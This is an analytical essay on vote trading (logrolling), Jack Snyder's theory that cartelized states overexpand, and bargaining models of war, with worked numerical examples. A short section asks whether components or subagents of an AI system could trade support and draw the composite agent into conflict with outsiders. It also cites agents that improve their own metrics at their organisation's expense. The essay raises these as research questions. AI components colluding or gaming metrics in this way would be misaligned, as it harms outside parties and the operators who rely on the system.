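# Logrolling among internal factions, imperial overexpansion, and AI systems made of parts

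## Vote trading, overexpansion and composite agents

In logrolling, each party backs a measure it does not want in return for support on one it cares about more. Political scientists developed the idea to explain how legislators trade votes on bills, and some have since applied it to foreign policy. Jack Snyder's *Myths of Empire* (1991) uses it to explain why several great powers ruined themselves by expanding. In his account, domestic groups with separate stakes in empire, armaments or economic self-sufficiency combined their programmes, and the state pursued them all. Some AI systems also consist of parts that work toward separate objectives. Whether bargaining among such parts could lead to aggression against outsiders is an open question that draws on voting theory and research on the causes of war.

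### Trading support

Suppose two legislators are voting on two bills, and each bill needs both votes to pass. The figures are each legislator's gain or loss if the bill passes.

| | Harbour bill | Railway bill |
|---|---|---|
| Legislator A | +5 | −2 |
| Legislator B | −2 | +5 |

If legislators A and B both vote on the merits, both bills fail and neither gains anything. If A votes for the railway in exchange for B's vote on the harbour, both bills pass and each comes out 3 ahead. Guerrero and Matter (2016), in *Revealing the Anatomy of Vote Trading*, trace the incentive to the rule of one vote per issue. A legislator cannot give his vote extra weight on the bill he cares about most, so he trades away his vote on a less important bill to gain support for it. The incentive is strongest when the margin is narrow, because a single vote then matters most. Guerrero and Matter searched more than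 nine million votes cast over forty years in the US Congress for pairs of members who each voted against their predicted position to help a bill the other sponsored. They found more of these exchanges than random error would produce, and more in the Senate than in the House, though their method cannot establish that any particular pair of votes was a trade.

Factions can also trade without formally exchanging votes. *Does Vote Trading Improve Welfare?* (Casella and Macé, 2020), a review of the theory, treats bundling as an implicit form of logrolling, in which several measures go into one package and pass or fail together. This form matters more for what follows because armies and ministries seldom vote on each other's plans but do agree to common programmes.

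Now suppose that taxpayers in a third district, with no seat in this small legislature, must pay 4 towards each bill. Together, the two legislators gain 6 and the taxpayers lose 8. The taxpayers are *outside cost-bearers*, people who pay part of the cost of a deal but have no say in it. In *The Paradox of Vote Trading*, Riker and Brams (1973) showed formally that trades can benefit the traders and still impose an "external cost on nontraders". Casella and Macé point out that trades can also benefit bystanders. There is no general reason for the total gains to exceed the total losses, so whether a given trade does harm depends on its details.

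A *component* is a part of a larger agent and has its own objective. It can be a faction in a state, or a module or subagent in an AI system (a subagent is a program to which another program hands part of a task). A software component "wants" an outcome only in the sense that its objective ranks that outcome above another. A *composite agent* is an agent whose outward conduct results from several components with partly different objectives. For example, a great power may present foreigners with one set of demands and one fleet, both the result of a bargain between an army, a navy and a treasury that agree on little.

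*Overexpansion* is expansion past the point where, for the state as a whole, its costs exceed its benefits. It covers *self-encirclement*, which means provoking a coalition of opponents stronger than oneself, and *imperial overextension*, which means expanding into outlying territory that costs more than it returns. Much of the argument depends on the fact that a shipyard or an officer corps may benefit greatly from an expansion that is disastrous for the country.

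### Why war is a puzzle

Political scientists' theories of war long treated a state mostly as one actor with one set of interests. Levy's *Domestic Politics and War* noted that none of the leading theories in political science included domestic politics, although historians gave it considerable attention when they explained particular wars.

It is hard to explain why an actor of that kind would go to war. *Rationalist Explanations for War* (Fearon, 1995) gives the standard statement of the problem. Fighting destroys things of value, so two states that foresee this could agree in advance on the division a war would probably produce and avoid the destruction.

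States A and B dispute a territory of size 1. If they go to war, A wins all of it with probability *p*, and otherwise B does. Fighting also causes losses worth *a* to A and *b* to B, both greater than zero. War is therefore worth *p* − *a* to A, which prefers any settlement that gives it a larger share. War is worth 1 − *p* − *b* to B, which prefers any settlement that gives A less than *p* + *b*. Both sides therefore prefer any settlement that gives A a share between *p* − *a* and *p* + *b*. This interval, the bargaining range, has a width of *a* + *b*, so it exists whenever fighting causes any loss. In Fearon's example, each side can pay $20 for an even chance at $100. War is then worth $30 to each, and both do better with any split from $31 and $69 to $69 and $31.

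The result depends on three assumptions. First, both states know that there is some true probability of victory, even if their estimates differ. Second, neither state is risk-seeking over the stakes. Third, the object in dispute is divisible. Fearon thinks this last assumption is less demanding than it sounds, because states can pay one another or bring other issues into the bargain. The United States bought Louisiana and Alaska, for example, and Mafia families have used lotteries to share out construction contracts they might have fought over.

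On Fearon's account, rational states may still go to war for two main reasons. First, a state may know things about its own strength or resolve that its opponent does not, and have reason to bluff about them. In the extreme case, both sides are certain of victory, each values war at $80, and no division of $100 satisfies both. Second, the states may find a division they both like but be unable to trust each other to keep to it, which Fearon calls a commitment problem. He grants that an indivisible prize could also cause a war, but finds that explanation less persuasive.

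All of this concerns states that act as single rational actors. Fearon set aside wars in which leaders benefit while soldiers and citizens bear the losses, though he called such mechanisms "very important empirically".

### Deciders who do not pay

The idea he set aside dates back at least to the eighteenth century, when Immanuel Kant argued that citizens who must bear the hardships of a war will hesitate to start one, while a ruler who escapes them may go to war for trivial reasons. The historical record only partly supports this. Levy's survey found that democracies had taken part in proportionately as many wars as other states, although they hardly ever fought each other.

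Jackson and Morelli (2007), in *Political Bias and War*, turned Kant's point into a model. They look at the pivotal decision-maker in a country, who may be a monarch, the median member of an oligarchy or the median voter. *Political bias*, written *B*, is this person's share of the spoils of war divided by his share of the wealth at risk. A value of 1 means that he weighs war as the country would. Let *w* be the country's wealth and *v* the rival's, *p* the chance of victory, *C* the fraction of its own wealth that each side burns by fighting, and *G* the fraction of the loser's wealth that the winner takes. With no payments on offer, the decision-maker wants war when

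*B* × *p* × *G* × *v* > [*C* + (1 − *p*) × *G*] × *w*.

An invented example shows how far the ruler's interest can differ from the country's. Two countries each have wealth of 100 and an even chance of winning a war. The war costs each of them 10, and the winner takes 20 from the loser, so each country can expect to lose 10 by fighting. The ruler of one country owns a tenth of its wealth but would take three tenths of the spoils, so his bias is 3. His expected gain is 3 and his expected loss is 2, which leaves him 1 ahead on average, while the rest of the country can expect to lose a total of 11.

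Even so, war need not follow. If the rival's leader is unbiased, a payment of 5 settles the matter: the ruler's cut is 1.5, which is better than 1, and the rival loses 5 instead of an expected 10. Jackson and Morelli show that two unbiased leaders can always avoid war in this way, provided that payments are possible and the treaty is enforceable. When the biases are strong enough, no payment will do. If both rulers in the example have a bias of 3, both want the war and neither can buy the other off. (A little bias can even pay. A country may gain from a belligerent leader who extracts money from its neighbours, so long as he does not drag it into wars it would rather avoid.)

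Political bias, in Jackson and Morelli's words, "breaks the unitary actor assumption", but only by separating the decider from the rest of the country. The decider still has a single, consistent set of preferences, and wants the war.

Logrolling can lead a state to expand further than any of its officials would have chosen alone. Imagine a colonial office that wants to annex land in the north and a navy ministry that wants to seize a base in the south. Each can block the other, and, as in the harbour and railway example, each venture is worth 5 to its sponsor and -2 to the other party. Left to itself, each would pursue only its own venture, but they trade support and the state does both. No official in the government had the double expansion as a first choice, so an investigator looking for a biased leader would find two officials who could each truthfully say they had wanted less. In Jackson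 and Morelli's model, a country can stop seeking unprofitable wars by putting a representative person in charge. Here the expansion results from the terms of a deal, and replacing either official with a similar one would leave those terms unchanged.

### The question for AI systems

Some of the conditions for logrolling exist in software. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan and colleagues, 2025) uses the term *emergent agency* for the possibility that new goals or capabilities arise when innocuous systems are combined. *Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* (2025) warns of agents that improve their own metrics at the expense of the organisation they serve, and *SCARCE* (2026) describes AI coding agents that bargain over places on a shared schedule. The question is whether components with separate objectives could trade support until the composite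 agent enters a conflict with outsiders (people, firms, governments or other AI systems) that none of the components would have started alone. Hammond and colleagues define conflict as a failure to cooperate among agents with different goals, whereas here the components cooperate with each other in a way that harms outsiders.

### What "no component would choose it" can mean

The phrase "none would have started alone" is ambiguous. People who say that no component would choose an outcome may mean any of three things, and evidence for one is often not evidence for the others.

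The mildest is *overshoot*, where the outcome exceeds every member's preferred level. The colonial office and the navy ministry each wanted one venture and got two, but both still gain 3 and would make the same deal again. Snyder's theory requires only overshoot. His coalitions consist of groups with an interest in expansion, militarism or autarky, so many of their members would have pursued some expansion on their own.

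A *common loss* is an outcome that leaves every component worse off than no deal would have. Suppose that the northern and southern neighbours respond to the two ventures by forming an alliance, which reduces each ministry's payoff by a further 4, to −1. Ministries that foresaw the alliance would have refused the bargain, so a common loss requires something more, such as a miscalculation or a series of deals whose combined effect nobody works out in time. Riker and Brams gave the classic example of such a series, with three voters and six proposals. Each swap benefits the two voters who make it at the time, but the trading as a whole takes every voter from 2 to 0. The trades defeat all six proposals, so the voters lose because the group does too little. Applying the example to empires therefore requires caution, because it shows that vote trading can make everyone worse off without pushing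 a group towards excess.

The most demanding claim, *sole control*, is that no component would have started any conflict if it alone were in control. Where this is true, there is also overshoot, because every component's preferred amount of conflict was zero. There need not be a common loss, because a component may judge that the measure it obtained outweighs the conflict.

The sole-control condition is also harder to satisfy than it looks. Every measure in a logrolling deal has a sponsor, a party that wants it enough to support other measures in exchange. If an attack on a neighbour is one of the traded measures, then some component wanted the attack and would presumably have ordered it under sole control. The exception is a component that would then have had to bear burdens that others now carry. The claim fits best where conflict is a by-product of the deal. Suppose a ministry of works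 wants to dam a border river for electricity, and a defence ministry wants bigger exercises near the same border to protect its budget. The neighbour would tolerate either one, but when it faces both at once, it concludes that an invasion is coming and mobilises. Neither ministry sought a war, and neither would have caused one if only its own measure had gone ahead.

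## How Snyder explains overexpansion by coalitions

Snyder starts by observing that industrial great powers have repeatedly damaged themselves by threatening or attacking others. Germany and Japan went furthest, and both ended up under foreign occupation. This is hard to explain, because the groups that may profit from a ruinous expansion, such as a colonial trading company or an army staff, are too weak to set national policy alone. Those who govern have the power to set it, but little reason to ruin their own state.

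Snyder argues that the immediate cause of overexpansion is the belief that a state can be secure only if it expands. This belief comes from domestic politics, because groups that combine their programmes by logrolling need a public reason for the result. A *strategic myth* is a false belief that expansion brings security, which a coalition spreads to justify its programme. Logrolling explains why the programme is so large, and the myth explains why the state continues with it after the harm becomes visible.

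### How narrow groups win

Small groups have an advantage over large ones when a policy helps a few people a lot and hurts many people a little. Suppose a colonial war is worth £10 million to a hundred firms and costs £30 million, which the government raises from 30 million taxpayers. On average, each firm gains £100,000 and each taxpayer loses £1. The firms will pay for lobbyists and friendly newspapers, while hardly any taxpayer will spend an afternoon opposing them. The economist Mancur Olson built a general theory of collective action on this asymmetry in the 1960s, and Snyder's account depends on it.

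The asymmetry explains how a group obtains one favour, but not how it could draw a state into conflict with other great powers, because other organised groups would also lose from that conflict and might object. Logrolling wins over these groups. For example, a general staff that would have opposed a new colony as a drain on its budget accepts it in exchange for more divisions at home. *Compounding* occurs when separate programmes add up to a total larger than any coalition member would have chosen.

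Combining the factions' programmes can also give a state more enemies. A state with one ambition may alarm one neighbour and reassure the rest. But if the army's programme threatens a neighbour's border, the colonial lobby's programme threatens a second country's possessions and the farmers' tariff shuts out a third country's grain, all three countries have a reason to ally, even though no faction in the coalition chose to face them together. Snyder's theory therefore fits self-encirclement particularly well, whereas a single greedy lobby could be enough to explain an unprofitable colony.

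Duck of Minerva's *China & Snyder's “Myths of Empire” (1)*, a post on an international relations blog, gives a more demanding version of the argument. In this version, none of the groups really wants a war, but logrolling combines their belligerent preferences into something more dangerous. This comes close to the claim of sole control, but Snyder's own statement requires only overshoot and is easier to defend.

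The third source of the groups' power is the state. Officers and colonial officials know things about foreign armies and distant territories that outsiders cannot easily check, and the public takes a threat announced by a war ministry more seriously than the same announcement from an arms manufacturer. Groups inside a governing coalition can therefore use the state's authority to promote their programmes. Taxpayers who would otherwise refuse to subsidise a shipyard may agree if they believe national survival depends on it. Because taxpayers outside the coalition bear much of the cost, its members can all gain from a policy that harms the country.

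### Gains, offensives and threats

Snyder sorts the arguments for expansion into three families. The first is that gains and losses accumulate. Expansionists claim that each conquest adds people and raw materials that make the next one easier, and that undeveloped regions are rich, easy to conquer and dangerous to leave for a rival. This argument appeals most to states that are almost self-sufficient in what they need for war, because one more conquest seems enough to close the gap. Japan's expansionists relied on it heavily, but found after each advance that Japan was still not self-sufficient.

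The fear about losses is that a small retreat at the edge of an empire will bring down the centre. The empire might lose resources or positions that shield other territory, or its allies might conclude that it will not keep its commitments. Snyder's most elaborate example is Fashoda, an outpost on the Upper Nile that a handful of French explorers claimed in 1898. British leaders reasoned that France might dam the river there and destroy Egypt's economy. They thought Britain would then lose the Suez Canal in an Egyptian revolt, which would cut its navy off from India and lead to a mutiny there and finally the collapse of the British economy. Snyder thinks every step of this argument fails under scrutiny, but even Lord Salisbury, a sceptical prime minister, accepted it, and Britain and France came close to war.

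The second family of myths is that attack has the advantage over defence. One such myth is that an empire can make itself secure by conquering unruly neighbours, although it then acquires a new frontier with new neighbours. Another is that a small force far forward can hold what a large one further back could not. Snyder notes that great powers have fought costly and unsuccessful wars in Afghanistan on this reasoning for two centuries. Great powers that believe attack has the advantage also see reason to strike a rising competitor before it grows too strong, and to strike first in any war that looks likely.

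According to the third family, threats make other states comply. The main enemy appears as what Snyder calls a paper tiger, implacably hostile but too weak or irresolute to resist a firm challenge. Smaller states are expected to "bandwagon", or join the side that threatens them instead of allying against it. Snyder finds the extreme forms in Germany and Japan, and a milder one in the Soviet Union under Nikita Khrushchev and Leonid Brezhnev. Soviet theorists described the United States as so aggressive that only superior Soviet power could make it accept détente, yet so passive that it would let the Soviets acquire that power.

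These beliefs are sometimes true, since some conquests benefit the conqueror, some surprise attacks succeed, and some small states do side with the strong. Snyder's case rests on the direction of the errors. Statesmen exaggerated the benefits of expansion and the prospects of attack, and they underrated defence and retrenchment. Ordinary mistakes should sometimes favour caution. If nearly all the errors favour the programmes of the groups in power, those groups' interests are a plausible cause.

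### Why leaders could not stop

A head of government usually has wider interests than shipbuilders or generals do, and should be the one to add up the costs. Snyder argues that such leaders often spread the myths themselves, because they had to reconcile the competing programmes of the groups that kept them in office. A prime minister who cuts one programme breaks the bargain with a powerful supporter, while the people who would benefit, mostly taxpayers, are scattered and may not notice. It is safer to give every supporter something and find a doctrine that counts it all as defence.

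After some years the doctrine restricts the leader too. The public now believes that retreat leads to collapse, so a prime minister who retreats looks like a fool or a traitor. Younger officials who learned the doctrine as fact now write the assessments that policy depends on. Snyder calls this process *blowback*: people come to believe their own side's propaganda. Neighbours who arm against the expanding state can then strengthen the belief by appearing to confirm that enemies surround it. A policy that began as an interest group's pretext may therefore come to look necessary even to people who want only security.

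Blowback helps explain how a coalition could reach a common loss, an outcome worse for every member than no deal. Groups that calculated correctly would abandon a bargain once it threatened to destroy them, but groups that have come to believe their own justification may keep to it. Snyder says that in several of his cases the myths hastened the fall of the elites that had profited from them. Logrolling alone produces an excessive programme, and in his account the myths are also needed to make it suicidal.

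This part of the theory is also the hardest to test. A minister who repeats a myth in a private letter may be lying to a colleague, may have believed the myth from the start, or may have begun as a cynic and persuaded himself. Only the last is blowback, and to show it a historian would need evidence of what the minister thought at two different times.

### Which states should overexpand most

The strength of all these pressures depends on who holds power. A group that bears a large part of a country's losses has a reason to avoid them. Olson calls this an *encompassing* interest in his later work. If a programme brings its sponsor 10 and costs the country 100, a sponsor that pays 1 per cent of the cost gains 9 overall, while one that pays 20 per cent loses 10 and will not ask for the programme.

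From this reasoning Snyder derives different predictions for four kinds of political order.

| Political order | Who decides | Predicted behaviour |
|---|---|---|
| Cartelized system | A few concentrated interest groups that hold most of the power | The most overexpansion, often on several fronts and slow to correct |
| Democracy | Leaders who answer to voters, who pay the costs | Limited overexpansion, with retreat when the costs become clear |
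| Unitary oligarchy | A small ruling body with a stake in the state as a whole | Limited overexpansion |
| Single dictator | One person whom nobody can overrule | Anything from caution to disaster, depending on the person |

Snyder calls the first of these orders a *cartelized system*. The Duck of Minerva post suggests that "oligarchy" would describe it better than "pluralism", because so few groups matter. However, Snyder draws an important distinction between a cartel, whose members each look after their own part of the state and negotiate with the others, and a unitary oligarchy, whose members share responsibility for the whole state.

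Democracy helps restrain overexpansion because voters who bear the burden of a war can remove the government that started it, and because open debate lets independent experts attack the myths. Neither safeguard is complete, since parties in a democracy also trade support and voters also believe stories about national danger. A dictator has an encompassing interest of a kind, because he may lose everything if the state falls, but nobody can correct his mistakes.

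Snyder attributes the differences among these orders to when each country industrialised. Early industrialisers such as Britain developed gradually, and economic power spread among many firms and investors who could move their money elsewhere. In countries that industrialised later and faster, large banks, heavy industry and the army grew up alongside an old landed elite, and each had concentrated interests that it could not easily shift to other uses. The Soviet Union industrialised later still, under a party that controlled the process and destroyed independent interest groups.

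Snyder tests the scheme on Germany, Japan, Britain, the Soviet Union and the United States. Germany and Japan are his cartelized systems, but both also became powerful after others had taken most of the available colonies, and they faced established empires with reasons to keep them out. A comparison of five countries cannot easily separate the effect of domestic cartels from the effect of becoming powerful late. Separating them requires evidence from inside each country, so the detailed German and Japanese histories matter more than the cross-national pattern.

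### Britain, the Soviet Union and the United States

Snyder's British case is about *social imperialism*, the use of success abroad to win support for the existing order at home. Its central figure is Lord Palmerston, who dominated British foreign policy for much of 1830 to 1865. Aristocrats still ran the government, but the Reform Act of 1832 had given many middle-class men the vote, and no party could count on a stable majority. An assertive foreign policy, presented as the advance of trade and liberty, appealed to both classes and reduced the pressure for further reform.

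Britain fought several unwise wars in these years, including an invasion of Afghanistan that ended in 1842 with the destruction of the retreating garrison. But it did not keep adding enemies until they combined against it. Governments abandoned ventures that cost too much, and in 1904 and 1907 Britain settled its main colonial disputes with France and Russia. Snyder attributes this moderation to a political system in which no narrow group permanently controlled policy. Britain's geography is a competing explanation, since an island with the strongest navy could survive mistakes that would have brought an invading army into a continental capital.

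The Soviet case is harder to fit into the scheme because Snyder treats the post-war leadership as a unitary system but also describes logrolling within it. Under Khrushchev and later Brezhnev, some parts of the Soviet elite wanted trade and arms control with the West, while the armed forces wanted new weapons and party ideologists wanted support for revolutions abroad. Leaders tried to satisfy all of them by relaxing tension and seeking advantage at the same time. A theory of détente that assumed American passivity made these aims look compatible.

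The policy provoked the United States, but the Soviet leaders drew back when events contradicted their picture of it. Snyder treats this as the main contrast with Germany and Japan, and it supports his prediction about unitary oligarchies. The Soviet case also shows that his categories are matters of degree, because a ruling body with a shared interest in the state was still dividing benefits among its parts. Nuclear weapons may also explain some of the caution, since they made the danger of persisting much clearer than it had been in 1914.

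Snyder describes a trade between two American foreign-policy camps after 1945. One camp, strong among Democrats and eastern business leaders, wanted to commit money and troops to Western Europe. The other, strong among conservative Republicans, cared more about Asia and especially about the communist victory in China. Neither could count on getting its programme through alone. Under a doctrine of resisting communism everywhere, each camp got commitments in the region it cared about and had to support commitments in the other region. This is an unusually clear case of compounding, since two regional policies added up to a global one.

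Snyder connects the resulting consensus to American overextension in Asia, including the war in Vietnam. The United States eventually gave up that war after its casualties and expense had turned much of the public against it, as he would expect of a democracy. But a realist can reasonably say that North Korea's invasion of the South persuaded Congress to fund the original military build-up, and that the bargain between the two camps was secondary. NSC-68, the government document that argued for rearmament, dates from the spring of 1950, but the money came only after the invasion that June.

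### Rival explanations

Realists would explain expansion by the lack of any authority above states. No one will rescue a country that falls behind, so a government may have good reason to expand even at great risk. A state that expects to be weaker than its rivals in ten years may do better to fight now, and a state that depends on imported fuel may be right to seize a supply before an enemy cuts it off. On this account, the leaders correctly understood that their situation was bad, so there are no myths to explain.

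*A Critical Review on the Book Myths of Empire* (Hejazi and Javadi Arjmand, 2024) classifies Snyder as a defensive neorealist who stays close to Kenneth Waltz, the main theorist of how the international system constrains states, but adds causes from inside the state. *Defensive realists* think that competition among states usually rewards moderation, because aggressors provoke other states to unite against them. *Offensive realists* think that it often rewards expansion. Snyder drew this distinction in *Myths of Empire* and sided with the defensive view. If states generally balance against threats, a well-informed government would stop expanding when its neighbours began to unite against it. Some governments kept expanding, and Snyder concludes that something at home prevented them from stopping.

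Fareed Zakaria's review essay *Realism and Domestic Politics* (1992) attacked the first premise of that argument, that states learn only moderation from the international system. A scholar who assumes this will blame every state's aggression on a domestic disorder, because the assumption leaves no other explanation. Many earlier realists had expected states to extend their influence as they grew stronger, even without cartels or myths. Zakaria wanted scholars to first establish how much of a state's conduct its international position explains, then use domestic politics to explain the rest.

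Zakaria's later book *From Wealth to Power* (1998) applied this approach to the United States in the late nineteenth century. Rose reviewed it with other works in *Neoclassical Realism and Theories of Foreign Policy*, an article on how international pressures and domestic conditions combine. Zakaria asked why the country became so rich and for decades acquired so little abroad. He argued that presidents controlled a weak central government and could not turn national wealth into policy, and that expansion came when the state grew stronger. In his account a strong central authority makes expansion possible, while Snyder relies on it to restrain the groups that want expansion. Both can be right if a capable state expands further when expansion is profitable and stops sooner when it is not, but neither the American nor the German case alone can show that.

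In *Is realism dead?*, Kapstein (1995) reviewed Snyder's book alongside two others that looked for the sources of international politics inside states. He called Zakaria's essay "penetrating" and referred readers to histories of Japan's economic dependence, which provide some of the best material for a realist reading. Kapstein thought structural realism had serious faults but, following the historian of science Thomas Kuhn, he expected scholars to keep using it until they had a replacement. He did not think the domestic theories were ready to replace it. His complaint applies to Snyder mainly because Snyder's theory explains why a state expands too far but relies on a realist account of the balance of power to determine how far would have been right.

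A second rival explanation is learned error. Leaders simplify a confusing world using lessons from a few vivid events, often ones they lived through when young. A generation that saw a quick victory will overrate attack, and one that saw appeasement fail will overrate firmness. These people are sincere and may have no stake in expansion. This view has the advantage of explaining beliefs that leaders also expressed in private letters and diaries, without assuming that anyone invented them for gain.

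Snyder tests explanations for the mistaken beliefs by looking at who held them. If formative experiences caused the errors, people of the same generation should have made similar ones, whatever their jobs. If interests caused them, people's beliefs should have favored their ministry's budget or their industry's profits, and the most extreme states should have been those where narrow groups were strongest. He finds the second pattern more often. He also notes that the mistaken beliefs persisted, whereas beliefs that served no one's interest should have weakened as contrary evidence accumulated.

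This answer is less decisive than it appears, because interest and experience usually predict the same belief. An admiral has an interest in a large navy, but he has also spent thirty years reading naval history and talking to other naval officers, and either could lead him to favor one. The two explanations make different predictions only in unusual cases, such as when an officer moves to another ministry or when a group's interests change while its members stay the same. Blowback makes them even harder to tell apart, since Snyder himself says that the later believers were sincere, so the strategic myth may have begun as propaganda and continued as an ordinary learned error.

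The third possibility is that some leaders like taking risks. Fearon's bargaining model assumes that neither state is risk-seeking, but a risk-seeking leader may prefer a small chance of a great empire to a safe settlement. Psychologists have found that people take more risks when trying to avoid a loss, and politicians who expect to lose office may have little to fear from a failed war. This explanation doesn't require a coalition or false beliefs about the odds.

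Snyder's scheme allows for gamblers among single dictators, whose conduct depends on their personalities. The gambling explanation is harder to apply to a collective leadership, which would have to contain a majority of gamblers or let one gambler have his way. Public claims that the enemy is weak and that allies will join the winner also seem to count against it, because people who knowingly take a long shot would not need to believe such things. They might still say them to win support, so private estimates of the odds are the best evidence, and they matter particularly for Japan in 1941.

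### Overexpansion without hindsight

Snyder's argument presupposes that we can recognise overexpansion. Calling an empire overextended after it has collapsed is easy but may be unfair to the people who built it. Suppose a government has a 60 per cent chance of gaining 100 and a 40 per cent chance of losing 100. The venture is worth 20 on average, so a sensible government might try it. If it fails, historians will call it a folly. Suppose another government accepts a 20 per cent chance of gaining 100 and an 80 per cent chance of losing 100, which is worth −60 on average. If it wins, it will look far-sighted, and no one will include it in a study of overexpansion.

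A study that selects its cases by their outcomes will thus include some reasonable gambles and miss some reckless ones. At Fashoda, for example, British policy succeeded because France withdrew without a war, although the reasoning behind the policy was, on Snyder's account, absurd.

One remedy is to check what informed people said beforehand. If officials with access to the same reports and no stake in the programme predicted that it would unite the country's neighbours, the danger was visible at the time. But every large policy has opponents, and after a disaster some of them will turn out to have been right, so a prediction counts for more when the critic correctly identified the mechanism, for instance by naming the states that would combine and why.

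Snyder relies more on persistence despite contrary evidence. A government may be excused for misjudging its neighbours once, but it is harder to excuse for repeating the policy after they have formed an alliance. However, once a state has made enemies, retreat may no longer pacify them, so it could be rational to continue a policy that it should not have started. It is therefore fairer to judge the state by its response to the first signs of a hostile coalition, when it could still have changed course without losing much.

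Inconsistency is a third kind of evidence, and historians can use it without knowing the outcome. A planner whose argument requires the enemy to be ferocious in one paragraph and passive in the next has probably started from the conclusion. But an enemy can be hostile and still unwilling to sacrifice much to act on its hostility, so historians have to check whether the planner had grounds for believing both or merely needed both to be true. With these checks, contemporaries could have judged that a state was overexpanding, though seldom with certainty.

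### Later tests

Many later studies have examined how domestic politics affects war, but few examine the trading of support. Benjamin Fordham's *Building the Cold War Consensus* (1998) comes closest. It covers the United States from summer 1949 to winter 1951, when the military budget more than tripled while plans for national health insurance and other social programmes dropped off the agenda. Fordham combined a history of the decisions with a statistical analysis of the economic interests behind support for and opposition to the Truman administration's foreign policy.

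Fordham argues that the events were connected because the administration needed conservative votes for an expensive foreign policy. To get them, it gave up much of its domestic programme and went along with a campaign against radicals in the unions and elsewhere. This is logrolling in the strict sense, but one side received a foreign policy and the other received domestic concessions, whereas in Snyder's account of the same period both camps received foreign commitments, so the total grew. Fordham's work supports the claim that trading made rearmament possible. It gives much less support to the claim that trading compounds foreign commitments, because only one of the traded programmes concerned foreign policy.

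In *Strongmen and Straw Men* (2012), Jessica Weeks tested something closer to the table of political orders. She classified autocracies by whether other members of the regime could punish the leader and whether those members were civilians or soldiers, then compared how often each type started military disputes with other states after the Second World War. Civilian regimes whose elites could restrain the leader were no more belligerent overall than democracies. Military juntas and regimes whose elites could not restrain the leader were more belligerent.

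The first result fits Snyder's expectation about unitary oligarchies, and the findings on personal rule fit his warning about dictators whom nobody can correct. But Weeks explains these results without logrolling. She argues that officers are more inclined than civilians to regard force as effective, and that personal dictatorships tend to select violent and ambitious men. The outcome she measures is the start of a dispute, which may be small, successful and worthwhile. Her study is good evidence that types of autocracy differ in belligerence, but it doesn't show whether logrolling is the reason or whether any of the disputes amounted to overexpansion.

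Snyder himself extended the argument to countries undergoing political change. In *Democratic Transitions, Institutional Strength, and War*, Mansfield and Snyder responded to the belief, prominent in American policy under President Bill Clinton, that spreading democracy would spread peace. They agreed that a world of mature democracies would probably be more peaceful. But the 1990s had brought both democratisation and nationalist conflict, and they thought the transition to democracy was itself dangerous.

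The mechanism resembles the one in *Myths of Empire*. Old elites that fear for their position must suddenly compete for mass support, and nationalism is an easy way to win it. Parties, courts and the press are too weak to settle disputes among the groups or expose false claims, so leaders hold unstable coalitions together with appeals against outside enemies. Snyder later described this combination more generally in *Realist-Liberal Divide?*, as populist ideologies that thrive where mass politics coexists with weak institutions. Mansfield and Snyder tested the claim on wars since the early nineteenth century, measuring how democratic each state was, whether that had recently changed, and how strong its central institutions were. They found a higher risk of war where a transition had stalled short of full democracy and institutions were weak.

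Vipin Narang and Rebecca Nelson challenged this result in *Who Are These Belligerent Democratizers?* (2009). They found that the statistical relationship rested on very few countries and depended heavily on the Ottoman Empire, which fought several wars as it was breaking up in the years before the First World War. By their count, no incompletely democratising state with weak institutions had taken part in an external war since then. Mansfield and Snyder defended their conclusion in the same journal, describing how particular transitions had led to war.

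The objection is serious for any claim about how common the pattern is. An average across nearly two centuries means little if one collapsing empire accounts for most of it, and the Ottoman wars have another obvious explanation, since neighbours had reason to attack a state that could no longer defend its provinces. Case histories can still show that elites in a particular country used nationalism to hold a coalition together. But even a sound statistical result would test a type of regime change rather than logrolling, because the data don't record who traded support with whom. To test logrolling, researchers would have to establish what each group wanted before the bargain, what it conceded, and whether the combined programme exceeded every group's original aim.

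## When traded favours harm those who trade them

An invented example, in which every gain and cost is known, shows when trading support does harm and who suffers it.

### Two projects and three components

Three components, A, B and C, decide by majority vote and share all losses equally. A wants a naval base abroad, B wants a protectorate over a small country, and C has no foreign ambitions. Each project is worth 10 to the component that wants it and nothing to the other two. One project alone causes friction with foreign powers, which leads to a total loss of 9, or 3 for each component. If both go ahead, the foreign powers expect further advances and resist, and the resulting conflict leads to a total loss of 24, or 8 each.

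| Outcome | A | B | C | Whole |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither project | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Base only | 7 | −3 | −3 | 1 |
| Protectorate only | −3 | 7 | −3 | 1 |
| Both projects | 2 | 2 | −8 | −4 |

Neither project can pass by itself, because two of the three components would each lose 3 from it. If A votes for the protectorate in return for B's vote for the base, both projects pass. A and B then gain 2 each and C loses 8, so the three together lose 4.

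With sole control, A would build the base, leave the protectorate alone and gain 7. B would do the reverse, and C would do nothing. None of them would start the conflict, so the example meets the demanding sole-control condition. But A and B both do better than they would without a deal, so the outcome is not a common loss.

The example holds whenever A and B can commit the state together but not separately, even without formal voting. For instance, two ministries might each be able to veto the other's plans while the cabinet ignores a third ministry.

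A agrees to the protectorate because it bears only part of the added cost. This second project raises the state's total cost from 9 to 24, an extra 15 for a benefit of 10. A's share of the extra cost is 5, but in return it gets the base, which is worth 7 to it, for a net gain of 2.

Without trading, the state misses out on a gain of 1, because the majority votes down the first project, which is worth 10 and costs 9. Trading gets that project approved, but also one that costs more than it is worth.

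### When the members gain and the whole loses

In the general case, *m* components make a deal, and each has one project in it worth *b*. The total cost is *T*(*m*), which *n* parties share equally, including the members. Each member gains *b* − *T*(*m*)/*n*, so the members want the deal if *T*(*m*) is below *n* × *b*. The whole gains *m* × *b* − *T*(*m*), so it loses if *T*(*m*) is above *m* × *b*. A deal that its members want and that harms the whole therefore requires

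*m* × *b* < *T*(*m*) < *n* × *b*.

In the example, this range runs from 20 to 30, and the two projects together cost 24. If they cost less than 20, the deal would benefit the whole, even though C would still pay. If they cost more than 30, A and B would refuse the deal.

The range widens as more people pay without having a project in the deal. At its upper end, the members accept costs of *n*/*m* times the benefits. If everyone who pays can vote and the members need a majority, costs must stay below twice the benefits. This limit does not apply when most payers have no vote. For example, five ministries that together bear a twentieth of the costs could all gain from a programme that costs almost twenty times what it is worth.

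If everyone who bears a cost is a member with a project in the deal, then *m* equals *n* and the range disappears. Without C in the example, A and B would have to split the 24 between them, each would end at −2, and they would refuse. The same conclusion holds for unequal shares. If everyone who bears a cost belongs to the deal and every member gains, the total must be positive, because it is a sum of gains. Charging each project its full cost would also eliminate the range.

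C already has a vote, but that alone does not protect it, since A and B do not need C's vote. C would not be safe even if it acquired a project of its own, because any two components could still make a deal that left out the third.

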